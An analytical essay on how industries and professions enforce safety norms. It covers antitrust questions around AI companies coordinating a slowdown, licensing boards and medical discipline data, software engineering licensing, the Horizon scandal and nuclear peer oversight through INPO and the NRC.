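Officials have given companies little certainty. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024. The Justice Department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment on Guidance* (2026) set a deadline of 21 May for public comment on possible replacements. In April the acting head of the department's antitrust division said he wanted America to be a giant in AI but did not want companies to break the rules on information sharing and collaboration, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

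Commentators disagreed about how much new protection companies needed. A March 2026 article in Lawfare argued that the mere perception of a threat from enforcers could deter cautious companies. The lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, replied that existing law allowed more joint safety work than others in the debate had suggested. An article in ProMarket warned that a defensive alliance of AI companies could become a front for a cartel, and suggested that companies ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states its view of a proposed arrangement. Just Security notes that such letters often take months.

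The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July 2026, would go further. It would let companies share information about listed dangers, including theft by hostile countries, help with building weapons and loss of human control over an AI system. It would also let them agree to delay or limit the development, release or use of AI if they first gave the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the planned restriction. The companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that other purposes played at most an insubstantial part. The department could still ask a court to stop an agreement likely to increase the risks overall.

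The bill does not clearly settle the case of the customer who resells access to criminals. It protects sharing information but expressly excludes boycotting from that protection. Its separate protection for agreed limits on the "use" of AI does not exclude boycotting, so the three companies might argue that it covers their refusal. The Justice Department would have to keep the companies' notice secret, and the bill would not require anyone to tell the customer what the notice contained.

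On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down together. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Leaders of the three other companies publicly expressed agreement that day, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said there was no need to wait for an exemption before starting work. Six days later, four paying subscribers sued all four companies, arguing that an agreed slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. They did not object to any company slowing down on its own.

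According to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026), the subscribers' complaint rests on the companies' public statements. Those statements could be evidence of an agreement, but rivals can endorse a proposal without promising one another to carry it out. Private plaintiffs could have sued even if the FTC and Justice Department had approved the talks, and a plaintiff who wins damages in an antitrust case receives three times the loss.

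The request for a waiver met strong resistance. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. He thought the combination would protect established companies from newcomers. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request "a ruse". The EU's top antitrust enforcer thought competition reduces the risks of AI, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

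Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted official guidance. One said industries had long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another doubted that the 1978 engineers' case allowed agencies to weigh safety against lost competition.

The AMA's record supports their suspicion, but safety agreements differ in whom they hurt. Leading companies that agree to delay their own best models give up revenue and let followers catch up, whereas those that jointly deny a start-up the models or chips it needs protect themselves from a competitor. The first kind of agreement has a much stronger claim to an exemption, provided the leaders do not also get rules that slow the companies behind them.

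### Mistakes, proportion and readmission

Even people with no interest in excluding a competitor can punish the wrong person. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 software teams have broken a norm, and that rumours spread about 16 of them and 49 of the 980 innocent teams. Only about a quarter of the accused teams are guilty. If an inquiry then upholds the charge against 12 of the accused guilty teams and, by mistake, five of the innocent ones, about 71 percent of the teams that face a boycott are guilty. The inquiry clears 44 innocent teams, but also four guilty ones.

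Scattered refusals can also make weak evidence look strong. If three teams shun a fourth after hearing the same rumour, others may think each team checked the facts independently.

In 1959 the New York Stock Exchange ordered its members to cut their private wire connections to the stockbroking firms of Harold Silver, a Texas dealer, without warning him or telling him why. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court held that the exchange's duty to police its members did not excuse a joint refusal to deal imposed without notice or a hearing. The Court later made clear that the lack of a hearing does not by itself make a boycott illegal. Still, a group that hears the accused is less likely to make a mistake and can better explain its decision if it has to.

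A refusal network that set up such hearings would be fairer, but it would also look more like the Fashion Originators' Guild. One solution is a panel without competing interests that hears both sides, publishes its findings, and leaves each practitioner to decide how to respond.

When clients respond separately to published findings, their combined response may be out of proportion to the offence. Suppose a team makes a minor mistake that deserves the loss of a tenth of its work for a year. If each of its 50 clients asks only whether another team would be slightly safer, nearly all of them may leave, and the business would close even though no single client acted harshly. A governing body can set one penalty for the whole offence, but it cannot force clients to return afterwards.

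Nobody in a scattered network has the authority to announce that a penalty is over. The AMA dropped its principle about unscientific practitioners in 1980, but in 1987 Judge Getzendanner found that the boycott had lingering effects, partly because the AMA had never plainly told its members that they were free to work with chiropractors. She ordered the AMA to send members the court's order and publish it in the association's journal.

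## The record of licensing boards and professional societies

A licensing board can demand evidence, hear the accused and stop someone practising, even if that person rejects the profession's norms. American boards have a mixed record. Serious cases can take years to resolve, discipline rates differ greatly between states, and boards seldom learn of a breach unless a patient, client or colleague reports it. Studies have linked licensing to higher prices more often than to better work. Texas began licensing software engineers in 1998, but few people took the examination created for them.

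### The Hyatt Regency complaint

On 17 July 1981, two suspended walkways in a Kansas City hotel fell into a crowded lobby and killed 114 people. The original design hung both walkways, one above the other, from the same long steel rods. The steel fabricator proposed two sets of rods instead, so that the lower walkway would hang from the upper one. The connections on the upper walkway then had to support both. According to Hoke (2007), a lawyer for the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE), the new design could bear only about 30 percent of the load the city required.

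Daniel Duncan, the project engineer, approved the change. Jack Gillum, the president of the firm, had put his professional seal on the structural drawings. In *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988), the Missouri Court of Appeals describes how the case against them proceeded:

1. A federal agency, the National Bureau of Standards, investigated the collapse and reported in May 1982.
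2. In February 1984 Missouri's engineering board filed a complaint against both engineers and their firm.
3. A separate state commission heard evidence for 27 days and issued a 442-page decision, which found grounds for discipline.
4. The case returned to the board, which revoked both engineers' licences and the firm's certificate.
5. A trial court upheld the revocations, and in 1988 the Court of Appeals did too.

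The hearing established facts that colleagues could hardly have learned from rumour. Duncan had assured an architect that the two-rod design was safe, but he had not done the necessary calculations. After the atrium roof collapsed during construction, the owner paid the firm to check the whole atrium, and Gillum promised to look at every connection himself. The firm checked only the roof steel, then reported that the walkways were satisfactory.

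The engineers argued that "gross negligence", one of the legal grounds for discipline, was too vague to enforce. The court replied that no statute could list every act that might qualify, and that any licensed professional knows to work with proper care. Under a standard this broad, professionals can't assume that whatever the rules don't specifically prohibit is allowed.

The board accused the engineers, but a separate body decided the facts, and the courts could correct either one. A refusal network has no comparable safeguards for the accused. The formal process was slow, though, and the board did not file its complaint until more than two and a half years after the collapse. The appeal ended about four years after that.

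ASCE, a voluntary society, judged the same disaster more leniently. Its conduct committee held that Gillum's seal made him responsible for the entire structural design and recommended expulsion. The society's governing board instead suspended him for three years, finding him "vicariously responsible" but not guilty of gross negligence or unprofessional conduct, both of which the state commission had found. Duncan was not a member, so the society could not discipline him. Hoke (2011) calls the case perhaps the first true test of the rule in ASCE's code that puts public safety first.

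### What happens to most complaints

Few complaints lead to long hearings. In the 2024–25 fiscal year, the Medical Board of California (2025) received 9,707 complaints, and its complaint unit closed 7,584 without referring them for full investigation.

| Reason for closing the complaint | Number |
|---|---|
| Insufficient evidence | 1,601 |
| Outside the board's jurisdiction | 1,586 |
| No violation of the medical practice law | 1,489 |
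| Complainant did not respond | 1,439 |
| Other reasons | 1,469 |

Some of these complaints may have been justified. In nearly a fifth of the closed cases, the person who complained stopped responding, and a patient who is ill or grieving may well give up. The Medical Board of California's *Enforcement Program Summary* (2025) gives the unit's average processing time as 180 days, before any investigation or hearing.

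A board can also dismiss a complaint that turns out to be true. In 2010 an oncology nurse told Michigan's authorities that Farid Fata, a cancer doctor, was giving patients drugs they did not need so he could bill their insurers. A year later the state replied that it had found no wrongdoing. Fata went on harming patients until his office manager filed a lawsuit in 2013 and federal investigators shut down his practice. A court sentenced him to 45 years in prison.

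When a board does act, it can choose penalties that don't end a career. Probation, for example, lets a doctor keep working under conditions such as supervision or further training. The Medical Board of California (2026) had 540 licensees on probation on 1 July 2026. Six recently resolved petitions to revoke probation had led to four revocations, one surrendered licence and one further term of probation. A board can therefore impose a heavier penalty if a doctor ignores the first.

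Boards need staff to conduct investigations, and the work can grow quickly. The North Carolina Medical Board's *2025 NC Medical Board Annual Report* (2026) says the number of investigations it opens each year has risen by more than 70 percent since 2020.

### Why discipline rates differ between states

Oshel and Steinbrook compared boards for the consumer group Public Citizen in *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards' Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023*. They counted actions that clearly limited a doctor's ability to practise, such as revocations, suspensions and licences surrendered during an investigation. They averaged three years to reduce the effect of chance. Ohio took 1.82 serious actions a year per 1,000 doctors, while neighbouring Indiana took 0.17. The national average was 0.81, down from 0.92 in 2019–2021.

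Indiana took 16 serious actions in three years; at Ohio's rate it would have taken about 170. Chance cannot explain a gap that large. Oshel and Steinbrook assume that doctors are equally likely to be incompetent or dishonest in every state, and conclude that the boards account for the differences.

That assumption is plausible for Ohio and Indiana, but the ranking also depends on which actions it counts. Oshel and Steinbrook leave out probation because they consider most of its conditions unenforceable. A board that prefers probation to suspension will therefore look lenient, even if it supervises doctors closely. Missing data could also affect the ranking. Pennsylvania's board for doctors with MD degrees, which has almost 56,000 licensees, had 30 serious actions in 2021, 13 in 2022 and none in 2023. That drop could reflect late or missing reports as well as weak enforcement.

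Small numbers tend to produce extreme rates, so economists usually adjust for them. Harris and Byhoff did this with data from 2010 to 2014 and found up to a fourfold difference between states in the rate of all disciplinary actions. Michigan Medicine's *For Doctors Behaving Badly, Punishments Vary by State* gives their national averages as 3.75 actions a year for every 1,000 doctors, of which 1.15 were serious. The fourfold difference is smaller than Public Citizen's elevenfold one, but it still means that the same conduct may have very different consequences in different states.

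None of these figures shows which rate is right. A high rate might reflect a vigilant board or one that punishes trivial mistakes. To find out, researchers would need an independent measure of how many dangerous doctors each state has, but no such measure exists.

### Doctors who offend again

*An Evaluation of Clinicians with Subsequent Disciplinary Actions* (2022), a study by Washington State's medical commission, found that 6.8 percent of the 975 clinicians the commission disciplined between 2008 and 2020 were disciplined again within that period.

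This is less reassuring than it sounds, because doctors disciplined near the end of the 12 years had little time to reoffend, and those who lost their licences had little opportunity. If the first penalties were spread evenly over the period, the average disciplined doctor had about six years in which to receive a second. At the national rate that Harris and Byhoff found, about 2.2 percent of all doctors would face an action in six years. On this rough comparison, a doctor who had already been disciplined was about three times as likely as the average doctor to face an action. In 2007, Grant and Alfred reported a higher repeat rate, with repeat offenders making up about 20 percent of doctors who had received severe sanctions.

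Almost half of the repeat penalties in Washington were for failing to comply with an earlier order. Some of those doctors may have ignored the order, while others may have misunderstood it. In 2017 the commission began assigning each disciplined doctor a compliance officer, with an introductory call and regular check-ins.

The repeat offenders had received an average of 3.2 complaints before their first penalty, which came an average of 7.3 years after a complaint. The commission therefore had warnings about many of them, although many doctors with several complaints may never have deserved discipline. More than half of the repeat offenders worked alone, compared with 7 percent of all practitioners in the state. The commission suggests that isolation might make people less aware of professional norms. Working alone also leaves fewer colleagues to notice a problem early.

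*Physician Discipline* (Arnhart and Wenghofer, 2023), a study of a national sample, found that requiring remedial education can reduce the likelihood of further sanctions. However, boards may order courses for the doctors they think most likely to improve, so the courses may not account for the whole reduction. The editors of the *Journal of Medical Regulation* acknowledge in *Addressing Recidivism* that data on repeat offending are sparse.

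### Colleagues who know and say nothing

Boards receive reports from patients, hospitals, government agencies and other boards, but colleagues are often best placed to recognise bad medicine. In 2009, DesRoches, Rao and colleagues asked a random sample of American doctors in seven specialties whether they report it, and 1,891 of the 2,938 eligible doctors (64 percent) replied (*Physicians' Perceptions, Preparedness for Reporting, and Experiences Related to Impaired and Incompetent Colleagues*, 2010).

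Seventeen percent of the doctors surveyed had direct personal knowledge, within the past three years, of a colleague who was incompetent or impaired, for example by alcohol or drugs. Of these 309 doctors, 67 percent had reported the most recent case to a hospital, clinic, professional society or other authority. The other third had not, although the profession has licensing boards, ethical codes and, in many states, a legal duty to report.

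| Where the doctor worked | Share who reported the colleague |
|---|---|
| University or medical school | 77% |
| Hospital or clinic | 76% |
| Group practice | 71% |
| Solo or two-person practice | 44% |

A doctor in a two-person practice who reports their partner may lose that partner and half the income that pays the rent. A hospital doctor can report to a department and more easily find another colleague. In the survey, graduates of foreign medical schools were also much less likely to report than graduates of American ones (45 percent against 73 percent). They may have felt less secure, but the survey could not establish the reason.

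The most common reason for not reporting, given by 19 percent of the 309 doctors, was the belief that someone else was dealing with the problem. Fifteen percent thought nothing would happen, and 12 percent feared retribution. If three doctors know about an incompetent surgeon and each independently has a 67 percent chance of reporting, there is a 96 percent chance that at least one will. But if each assumes that another has already reported, the board may receive no report. These doctors resemble second-order free riders, except that some of them believed someone was already handling the problem.

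The true reporting rate may be lower than 67 percent, because people tend to describe their own conduct favorably. But a doctor who stayed silent may have had a reasonable doubt. NEJM Clinician noted in its commentary on the survey that incompetence in medicine is not always clear-cut.

More recent evidence also shows a gap between principle and action. The review *Health professions education and unprofessional behaviour in the global south* cites one survey in which 72.7 percent of respondents thought doctors should report unprofessional colleagues, and another in which only 15.5 percent of students were willing to report incidents. Students depend on senior doctors for grades and references, so their answers may not predict what qualified doctors would do.

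People can also misuse reporting systems to target colleagues. *Focused Professional Practice Evaluation and the Weaponization of Anonymous Reporting* surveyed about 120 doctors on hospital reviews of their competence. Only 27.9 percent said the hospital always told them when someone filed a report, and 62.3 percent described inconsistent treatment. One wrote, "Chair targets enemies." Doctors with a grievance were probably more likely to answer, so these percentages are weak evidence about hospitals in general. Still, the responses show why an accused person needs to know the allegation and have a chance to reply.

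A licensing board may take no action even after a colleague has reported a doctor and a hospital has acted. Public Citizen's *State Medical Boards Fail to Discipline Doctors With Hospital Actions Against Them* identified 5,887 doctors who had no record of state board action, although a hospital or other institution had restricted or removed their privileges to treat patients there. They made up about 55 percent of all doctors with such a hospital record. Hospitals can restrict a doctor for reasons that do not justify taking away a licence, but some of these doctors could have moved to another hospital.

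### Whether licensing improves quality

A licence can protect people even if nobody complains, because it keeps out those who have not trained or passed an examination. It also reduces competition, so practitioners can charge more. The economist Morris Kleiner has spent decades trying to measure both effects.

In 2000, Kleiner and Robert Kudrle compared the teeth of new US Air Force recruits from states with strict and lenient dental licensing. Recruits from the strict states did not have healthier teeth, but dental care cost more in those states. The White House's 2015 report *Occupational Licensing: A Framework for Policymakers* reviewed the wider research. Stricter licensing was associated with higher prices in nine of the 11 studies on prices, and with better quality in only two of the 12 studies on quality.

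Most of this research compares strict licensing with looser licensing, so it provides little evidence about what would happen if anyone could practise dentistry. Midwifery is a better test, because American states and cities began requiring midwives to hold licences at different times in the early twentieth century. Anderson, Brown, Charles and Rees found in 2020 that the requirement reduced deaths among mothers by roughly 7 percent. Midwives' training varied widely at the time, and a basic requirement could prevent dangerous mistakes. Requiring another year of study for dentists who are already competent may help much less.

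Kleiner and Evan Soltas (2023), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, compared occupations that some states license and others do not. They estimated that licensing reduced the total benefit that workers and consumers got from an occupation by about 12 percent. Consumers seemed to value the licensed service more, but only enough to offset about 80 percent of the higher price. The result does not cover occupations that every state licenses, such as surgery.

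Customers may pay little attention to licences when they have other information. Farronato, Fradkin, Larsen and Brynjolfsson studied an online market for home repairs and found that customers cared far more about prices and reviews than about whether a tradesperson's licence had been verified. Stricter licensing rules were associated with higher prices but not with greater customer satisfaction.

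The case for a licence is stronger when the person who may be harmed is not the customer. A homeowner can usually judge a painter's work, but a rejected loan applicant cannot inspect the credit model and did not choose the team that built it, so reviews from satisfied lenders would offer the applicant no protection. The licence must still test for something that prevents the harm. An examination in statistics would not stop the second team in the credit case, because that team already knows what its tests found.

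### The software engineering examination

Texas initially let experienced software engineers get a licence without an examination. After it ended that route in 2006, applicants had to take an examination in another branch of engineering. A software examination was not introduced until 2013, according to *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018), published by the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE). NSPE had helped develop that examination with the Texas board and two groups from IEEE, the institute for electrical and computer engineers.

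Only 81 candidates took the software engineering licensing examination in its first five annual sittings, according to NCEES, which administered it and discontinued it after April 2019. In April 2017, it had 15 first-time candidates, compared with 317 for the chemical engineering examination and 37 for agricultural and biological engineering.

A candidate first had to pass an examination in engineering fundamentals. IEEE-USA notes that many competent software engineers have backgrounds that do not prepare them for it. An NCEES official told NSPE that people also have little incentive to take an examination when boards do not regulate the work. Programmers could earn good salaries without a licence, and employers seldom asked for one. The failure is therefore better evidence about voluntary licensing than about what a compulsory licence would achieve.

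ACM opposed licensing as premature and said in 1999 that licensing would not solve the problems of software quality and reliability. A task force that included the software safety specialists John Knight and Nancy Leveson argued in 2000 that there was no agreed body of knowledge that would assure the public of a software engineer's competence. It also objected that the fundamentals examination covered subjects most software engineers did not need, such as chemistry and thermodynamics. The small number of candidates later supported this objection.

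ACM's argument is weaker against a narrow requirement for dangerous systems. A legislature could require a qualified person to approve the software in a radiotherapy machine without licensing everyone who builds websites. It could also regulate the product, as aviation authorities do when they approve an aircraft's software without licensing each programmer. Regulating the product avoids deciding who is a software engineer, but someone who falsifies a test remains free to work elsewhere.

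### How ACM uses its powers

Gotterbarn and Kreps, in *Being a Data Professional*, point out that doctors, lawyers, accountants and architects can lose permission to practise if they break their profession's code. ACM cannot impose that penalty, and most of its cases concern the research community that uses its journals and conferences.

| Type of complaint | Received | Suitable for investigation |
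|---|---|---|
| Plagiarism and other publication offences | 100 | 35 |
| Harassment | 10–15 | 5–10 |
| Other breaches of the code of ethics | 5–10 | 2–5 |

California's medical board receives about 62 complaints a year for every 1,000 doctors it licenses. ACM has roughly 100,000 members, so it receives at most about 0.1 complaints a year under its code for every 1,000. These rates can't be used to compare how well doctors and programmers behave, because a patient knows which doctor to complain about, while someone harmed by software seldom knows who wrote it or whether that person belongs to ACM.

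Besides banning violators from publishing, ACM may bar them from events, office or awards, in some cases for life, according to SIGCHI, its group for people who study how humans use computers. ACM is therefore a gatekeeper for academics, much as medical journals are for drug researchers.

The procedure gives the accused considerable protection. Under the rules ACM used in 2022, its council heard both sides and then voted by secret ballot on whether a violation was more likely than not. The president alone decided any appeal. An ACM Appeals Committee now hears appeals, which must reach it within 30 days and include new material or other substantive information.

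The same rules required complainants and witnesses to keep the proceedings confidential, and a breach could itself violate the code. They also forbade retaliation against anyone who reported in good faith. A member who retaliated could face a complaint, but ACM had no power over an employer that dismissed a witness. In the credit case, the junior analyst would have to keep the complaint confidential while still at risk of retaliation from the person most able to punish them.

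### Horizon and the call for a register

Fujitsu supplied the Horizon accounting system to Britain's Post Office. Faults in the system could make it look as if money was missing from a branch. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters, the people who ran local branches, in cases that relied on Horizon data. Some went to prison. In 2019 the High Court found that Horizon contained bugs that could cause false shortfalls, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law quashing most of the convictions.

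BCS, Britain's chartered institute for IT, responded by calling for people in high-stakes technology jobs to join a professional register and be held to an independent standard of conduct. BCS already ran voluntary registers, so it stood to gain members and influence if registration became compulsory. In 2026 registration was still voluntary, and people could build or maintain a system like Horizon without a licence.

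A register might have helped, since engineers who knew about the faults could have cited a duty to disclose them, and any who misled a court could have lost the right to do such work. But managers and lawyers at the Post Office, not engineers, decided to prosecute. The lawyers already belonged to regulated professions, and this did not prevent years of unsafe prosecutions.

Courts in England also presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't. Subpostmasters had little chance of producing such evidence, because Fujitsu and the Post Office held the technical records. Changing that presumption, or requiring prosecutors to disclose known faults, might have protected more people than a register of engineers.

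### Capture and slow rules

Working members of the profession hold a majority on most American licensing boards. In *Foxes at the Henhouse* (2017), the law professor Rebecca Allensworth examined nearly 1,800 boards and found that the law required such a majority on about 85 percent of them. These practitioners know enough to recognise bad work, but they may also sympathise with the accused or want to keep out competitors, as North Carolina's dentists did.

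A captured board would probably be strict about who may enter the profession and lenient with people already in it. Oshel blames weak medical discipline partly on doctors' domination of the boards, according to The Hospitalist, but he also blames inadequate budgets. The two causes can look alike from outside, but replacing the doctors on a board would not increase its budget. In one Texas case, at least 17 patients accused a neurologist of sexual misconduct. The board restricted his licence in 2004 but let him treat women again ten years later. A former board president said that a tight budget had kept the board from hiring expert witnesses and made it anxious to avoid an appeal.

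Boards can also spend their limited resources on the wrong cases. Sawicki argues in *Character, Competence, and the Principles of Medical Discipline* that medical boards may have lost sight of their primary goal. One of her concerns is that they discipline doctors for bad conduct that has little to do with medical care.

Legislatures can reduce the risk of capture by separating the people who investigate from those who judge, as Missouri did in the Hyatt case, and by appointing members from outside the profession. Half the members of Britain's General Medical Council, which registers doctors, are not doctors, and a separate tribunal service has decided serious cases since 2012. Outsiders may still defer to the experts on a board, so having many of them does not guarantee its independence.

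Records also let other people check a board's work. American boards and hospitals must report serious actions to the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal database. Hospitals must consult it before giving a doctor privileges and at least every two years afterward. Like the labels in Kandori's model, the database lets a hospital learn about a stranger's past without knowing anyone who worked with them. But the public cannot look up individual doctors in it and must rely on what the state boards publish.

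Slow rule-making is harder to fix. Texas licensed its first software engineers 15 years before a suitable examination existed, and programming changed greatly in that time. A board can avoid some of the delay by applying a general duty of care to new technology. Missouri's board disciplined Duncan and Gillum without needing a rule about walkway rods. Before anyone has been harmed, though, practitioners often want to know exactly what they must do, and they may not be able to work that out from a general duty.

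### Where a governing body's authority ends

A licensing law has to define the work it covers, and boards sometimes apply the definition too broadly. In Oregon, Mats Järlström, who had a degree in electrical engineering but no American licence, wrote to officials with a mathematical criticism of how they timed yellow traffic lights. The state engineering board fined him $500 for practising engineering without a licence. In 2018 a federal court ruled that the state had violated his right to free speech.

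These boundaries are even harder to draw in software. In Alberta, Canada, the engineering regulator asked a court to stop a technology company's staff from calling themselves software engineers. The court refused in 2023, finding no evidence that the title put the public at risk, and the province then exempted the title from its restrictions. A board that controls only a job title has little power over people who do the same work under another title.

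Private certification reaches even fewer people. The American Board of Anesthesiology certifies doctors who have completed specialist training and passed its examinations. Many hospitals require its certificate, though the law does not. In 2010 the board announced that it would revoke the certificate of any anesthesiologist who took part in an execution by lethal injection. It adopted the American Medical Association's position that a doctor's job is to preserve life.

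The threat gives certified anesthesiologists a strong reason to refuse, since they could lose their hospital work. Prisons can still use a doctor without the certificate, a nurse, a paramedic or trained prison staff, and executions have continued. The rule may well keep the specialty's skills out of executions, but it may not prevent executions or make them less painful. It may even do harm, because the substitutes may be less skilled at finding a vein or recognising that a prisoner is still conscious.

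A licensing board's authority covers every doctor in the state, but state law can limit which norms it enforces. In 2007, North Carolina's medical board warned doctors that it might discipline anyone who took an active part in an execution. State law required a doctor to be present, however, and in 2009 the state's Supreme Court ruled that the board could not punish doctors for taking part. The anesthesiologists' board, a private body, did not depend on a legislature for its powers and could keep its stricter rule, though the rule applied only to doctors who wanted its certificate.

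## Peer pressure backed by a regulator

Colleagues often know who is doing dangerous work but cannot stop them, and the official bodies with the power to do so are often unaware of it. Some industries combine the two by having companies check one another, with a public authority ready to act if that fails. The American nuclear industry has the strongest such arrangement, although much of the evidence for its success comes from people in the industry. The chemical industry's programme had no public authority enforcing its code, and its members did not cut pollution faster than other companies. Biologists who paused some genetic experiments in 1974 wrote safety rules that a government funder soon made a condition of its grants.

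### What a backstop regulator adds

A backstop regulator is a public authority that can step in when peer enforcement fails. Suppose a company gains 10 by postponing a safety repair and loses 4 from its peers' disapproval. The regulator could impose a loss of 50 but has only a 10 percent chance of noticing the problem, which adds an expected loss of 5. The total expected loss of 9 is less than the gain, so the company postpones the repair. If peers inspect the plant and tell the regulator what they find, the regulator's chance of noticing might rise to 30 percent. The company would then expect to lose 19 and would make the repair.

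A backstop regulator may seldom have to punish anyone, unlike the specialised enforcers in models of repeated dealings. Companies that fear stricter rules for everyone have a reason to restrain the worst among them. The regulator can also act against a company that ignores its peers or never joined their group.

But the regulator and the peers may each rely too much on the other. If the regulator trusts the peers to inspect, its own chance of noticing a problem might fall to 2 percent. If the peers then keep quiet, the company expects to lose only 5, and safety is worse than before they divided the work.

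### Why nuclear operators watch one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Little radiation escaped, but the accident hurt every company that ran a reactor. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied the nuclear industry as a possible model for oil companies. It wrote in 2011 that the public reaction to Three Mile Island had kept the industry from expanding for more than three decades. High building costs also discouraged new plants. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, Germany permanently closed eight of its 17 reactors within months, although their owners had no part in the accident.

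This is systemic risk in the strict sense, because one company's failure spreads to the others through politics and public fear. Joseph Rees named *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the first detailed account of how the industry responded, after this shared danger. Suppose 26 companies run reactors, and one can save 3 by postponing repairs that would lower the chance of a serious accident by one percentage point. An accident would cost that company 200 and each of the other 25 companies 50. Postponing the repairs adds 2 to the company's expected losses, so it comes out 1 ahead, but it adds 12.5 to the combined expected losses of the others. Each of them expects to lose only 0.5, which may be too little to justify inspecting the plant alone, so they do better to share the cost of inspectors.

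Few technical professions have such a strong reason to police themselves. One lender's unfair credit model might embarrass other lenders, but a government is unlikely to shut down every lender's models because of it.

### Inspections, grades and insurance

A presidential commission on Three Mile Island told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards, and also recommended strict federal standards. In December 1979 the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit whose board consists mainly of operators' chief executives. The companies also wanted to avoid tougher rules from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, according to StoneTurn, a consultancy that reviewed nuclear safety for another federal commission in 2011.

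Around 2010, INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. Its teams had about 20 members. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies for that one inspection. They studied the site's data for two weeks, then spent two weeks on site watching how people ran and maintained the plant and how operators handled simulated emergencies. INPO did not write its reports as checklists, to discourage companies from doing just enough to tick each box.

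Once a year INPO's president met the chief executives of all 26 companies in a private room and told them every site's grade, from 1 (the best) to 5. About 40 percent of sites had a 1, and 10 to 15 percent had a 3 or 4. A chief executive whose site had a 4 had to explain it at the meeting. A 5, which no site had received since the late 1980s, led to a shutdown. At a larger dinner, INPO congratulated only the sites with a 1. StoneTurn's summary of Rees calls this "management by embarrassment", but a poor grade could also lead other companies to lend staff to the struggling plant.

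Better grades also lowered a site's premiums from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that covers damage to its members' plants. The insurer required each operator to belong to INPO or show that it had equivalent oversight. Membership is legally voluntary, but an operator that left would risk losing its insurance. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* includes INPO's own statement that every company responsible for operating an American nuclear plant has been a member continuously.

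INPO had no legal power to close a plant, but the NRC did. The two organisations met four times a year, and INPO told the NRC when it found serious problems at a particular plant.

INPO and the NRC's best-known joint case was Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by Philadelphia Electric. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported widespread safety problems, including employees asleep at work. INPO sent more inspectors, met company officials and wrote increasingly critical letters, but the problems continued. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. The Deepwater Horizon commission credits INPO's concerns with prompting the order. When the company submitted a recovery plan, a panel of industry experts convened by INPO condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

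More than two years of peer criticism had failed to fix the plant, which is good evidence that INPO needed the NRC behind it. The NRC also benefited from INPO, because a company would find it hard to claim that critics who ran the same kind of plant did not understand the business, as it might claim about officials.

### How much INPO achieved

American reactors became more reliable after 1979. StoneTurn puts the rate of emergency shutdowns at 0.36 per reactor per year, down from several a year in the early 1980s. But the NRC also changed its rules on training, control rooms and emergency planning after Three Mile Island, and operators gained decades of experience. There was no comparable group of American plants outside INPO, so the trend cannot show how much of the improvement INPO caused. In the mid-1980s INPO itself found that American plants performed worse than those in Germany, France,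 Japan and Switzerland, which suggests there were other ways to run reactors well.

The claim that peer pressure made the difference depends largely on accounts by people in the industry. Rees obtained INPO documents from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility subject to freedom-of-information law, rather than from INPO. StoneTurn could not meet with INPO and relied mainly on Rees and on testimony by INPO's chief executive. These sources describe convincingly how executives responded to one another, but they do not measure how many accidents peer pressure prevented.

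INPO keeps its assessments confidential so that plant staff will speak freely, and it fought the consumer advocate Ralph Nader in court for nine years over this. In 1985 a group of industry leaders recommended publicly naming the best plants and those that needed special attention. StoneTurn reports that the industry accepted all of the group's recommendations except this one. Confidentiality may help inspectors learn about mistakes, but it leaves people who live near a plant dependent on the NRC to act on what INPO finds.

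The NRC has also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner layer to hold back the pressurised water. The NRC had just rated the plant in its top category, and INPO's inspections had not prevented the damage either. The NRC's inspector general concluded that concern about the cost of a shutdown could influence headquarters staff. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, had warned of such deference in *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), which quotes an NRC official as saying in 1987 that the agency had essentially left the industry to regulate itself.

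Examples from other industries suggest that self-policing can fail when the regulator plays only a small role. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The SEC's chairman ended the programme during the 2008 financial crisis, calling it "fundamentally flawed". Electric utilities had a voluntary plan for storing coal ash in 2008, when an earthen dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of it. The Deepwater Horizon commission chose these examples to warn against self-policing without government oversight, so they do not show how often such self-policing fails.

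The commission still wanted oil companies to create a body like INPO. It acknowledged that they were more numerous and varied than nuclear operators, guarded their technology from competitors and would need assurance that cooperating on safety did not violate antitrust law. But the government controls access to offshore oil, so it could require companies to join as a condition of drilling, a rule equivalent to the nuclear insurer's membership requirement.

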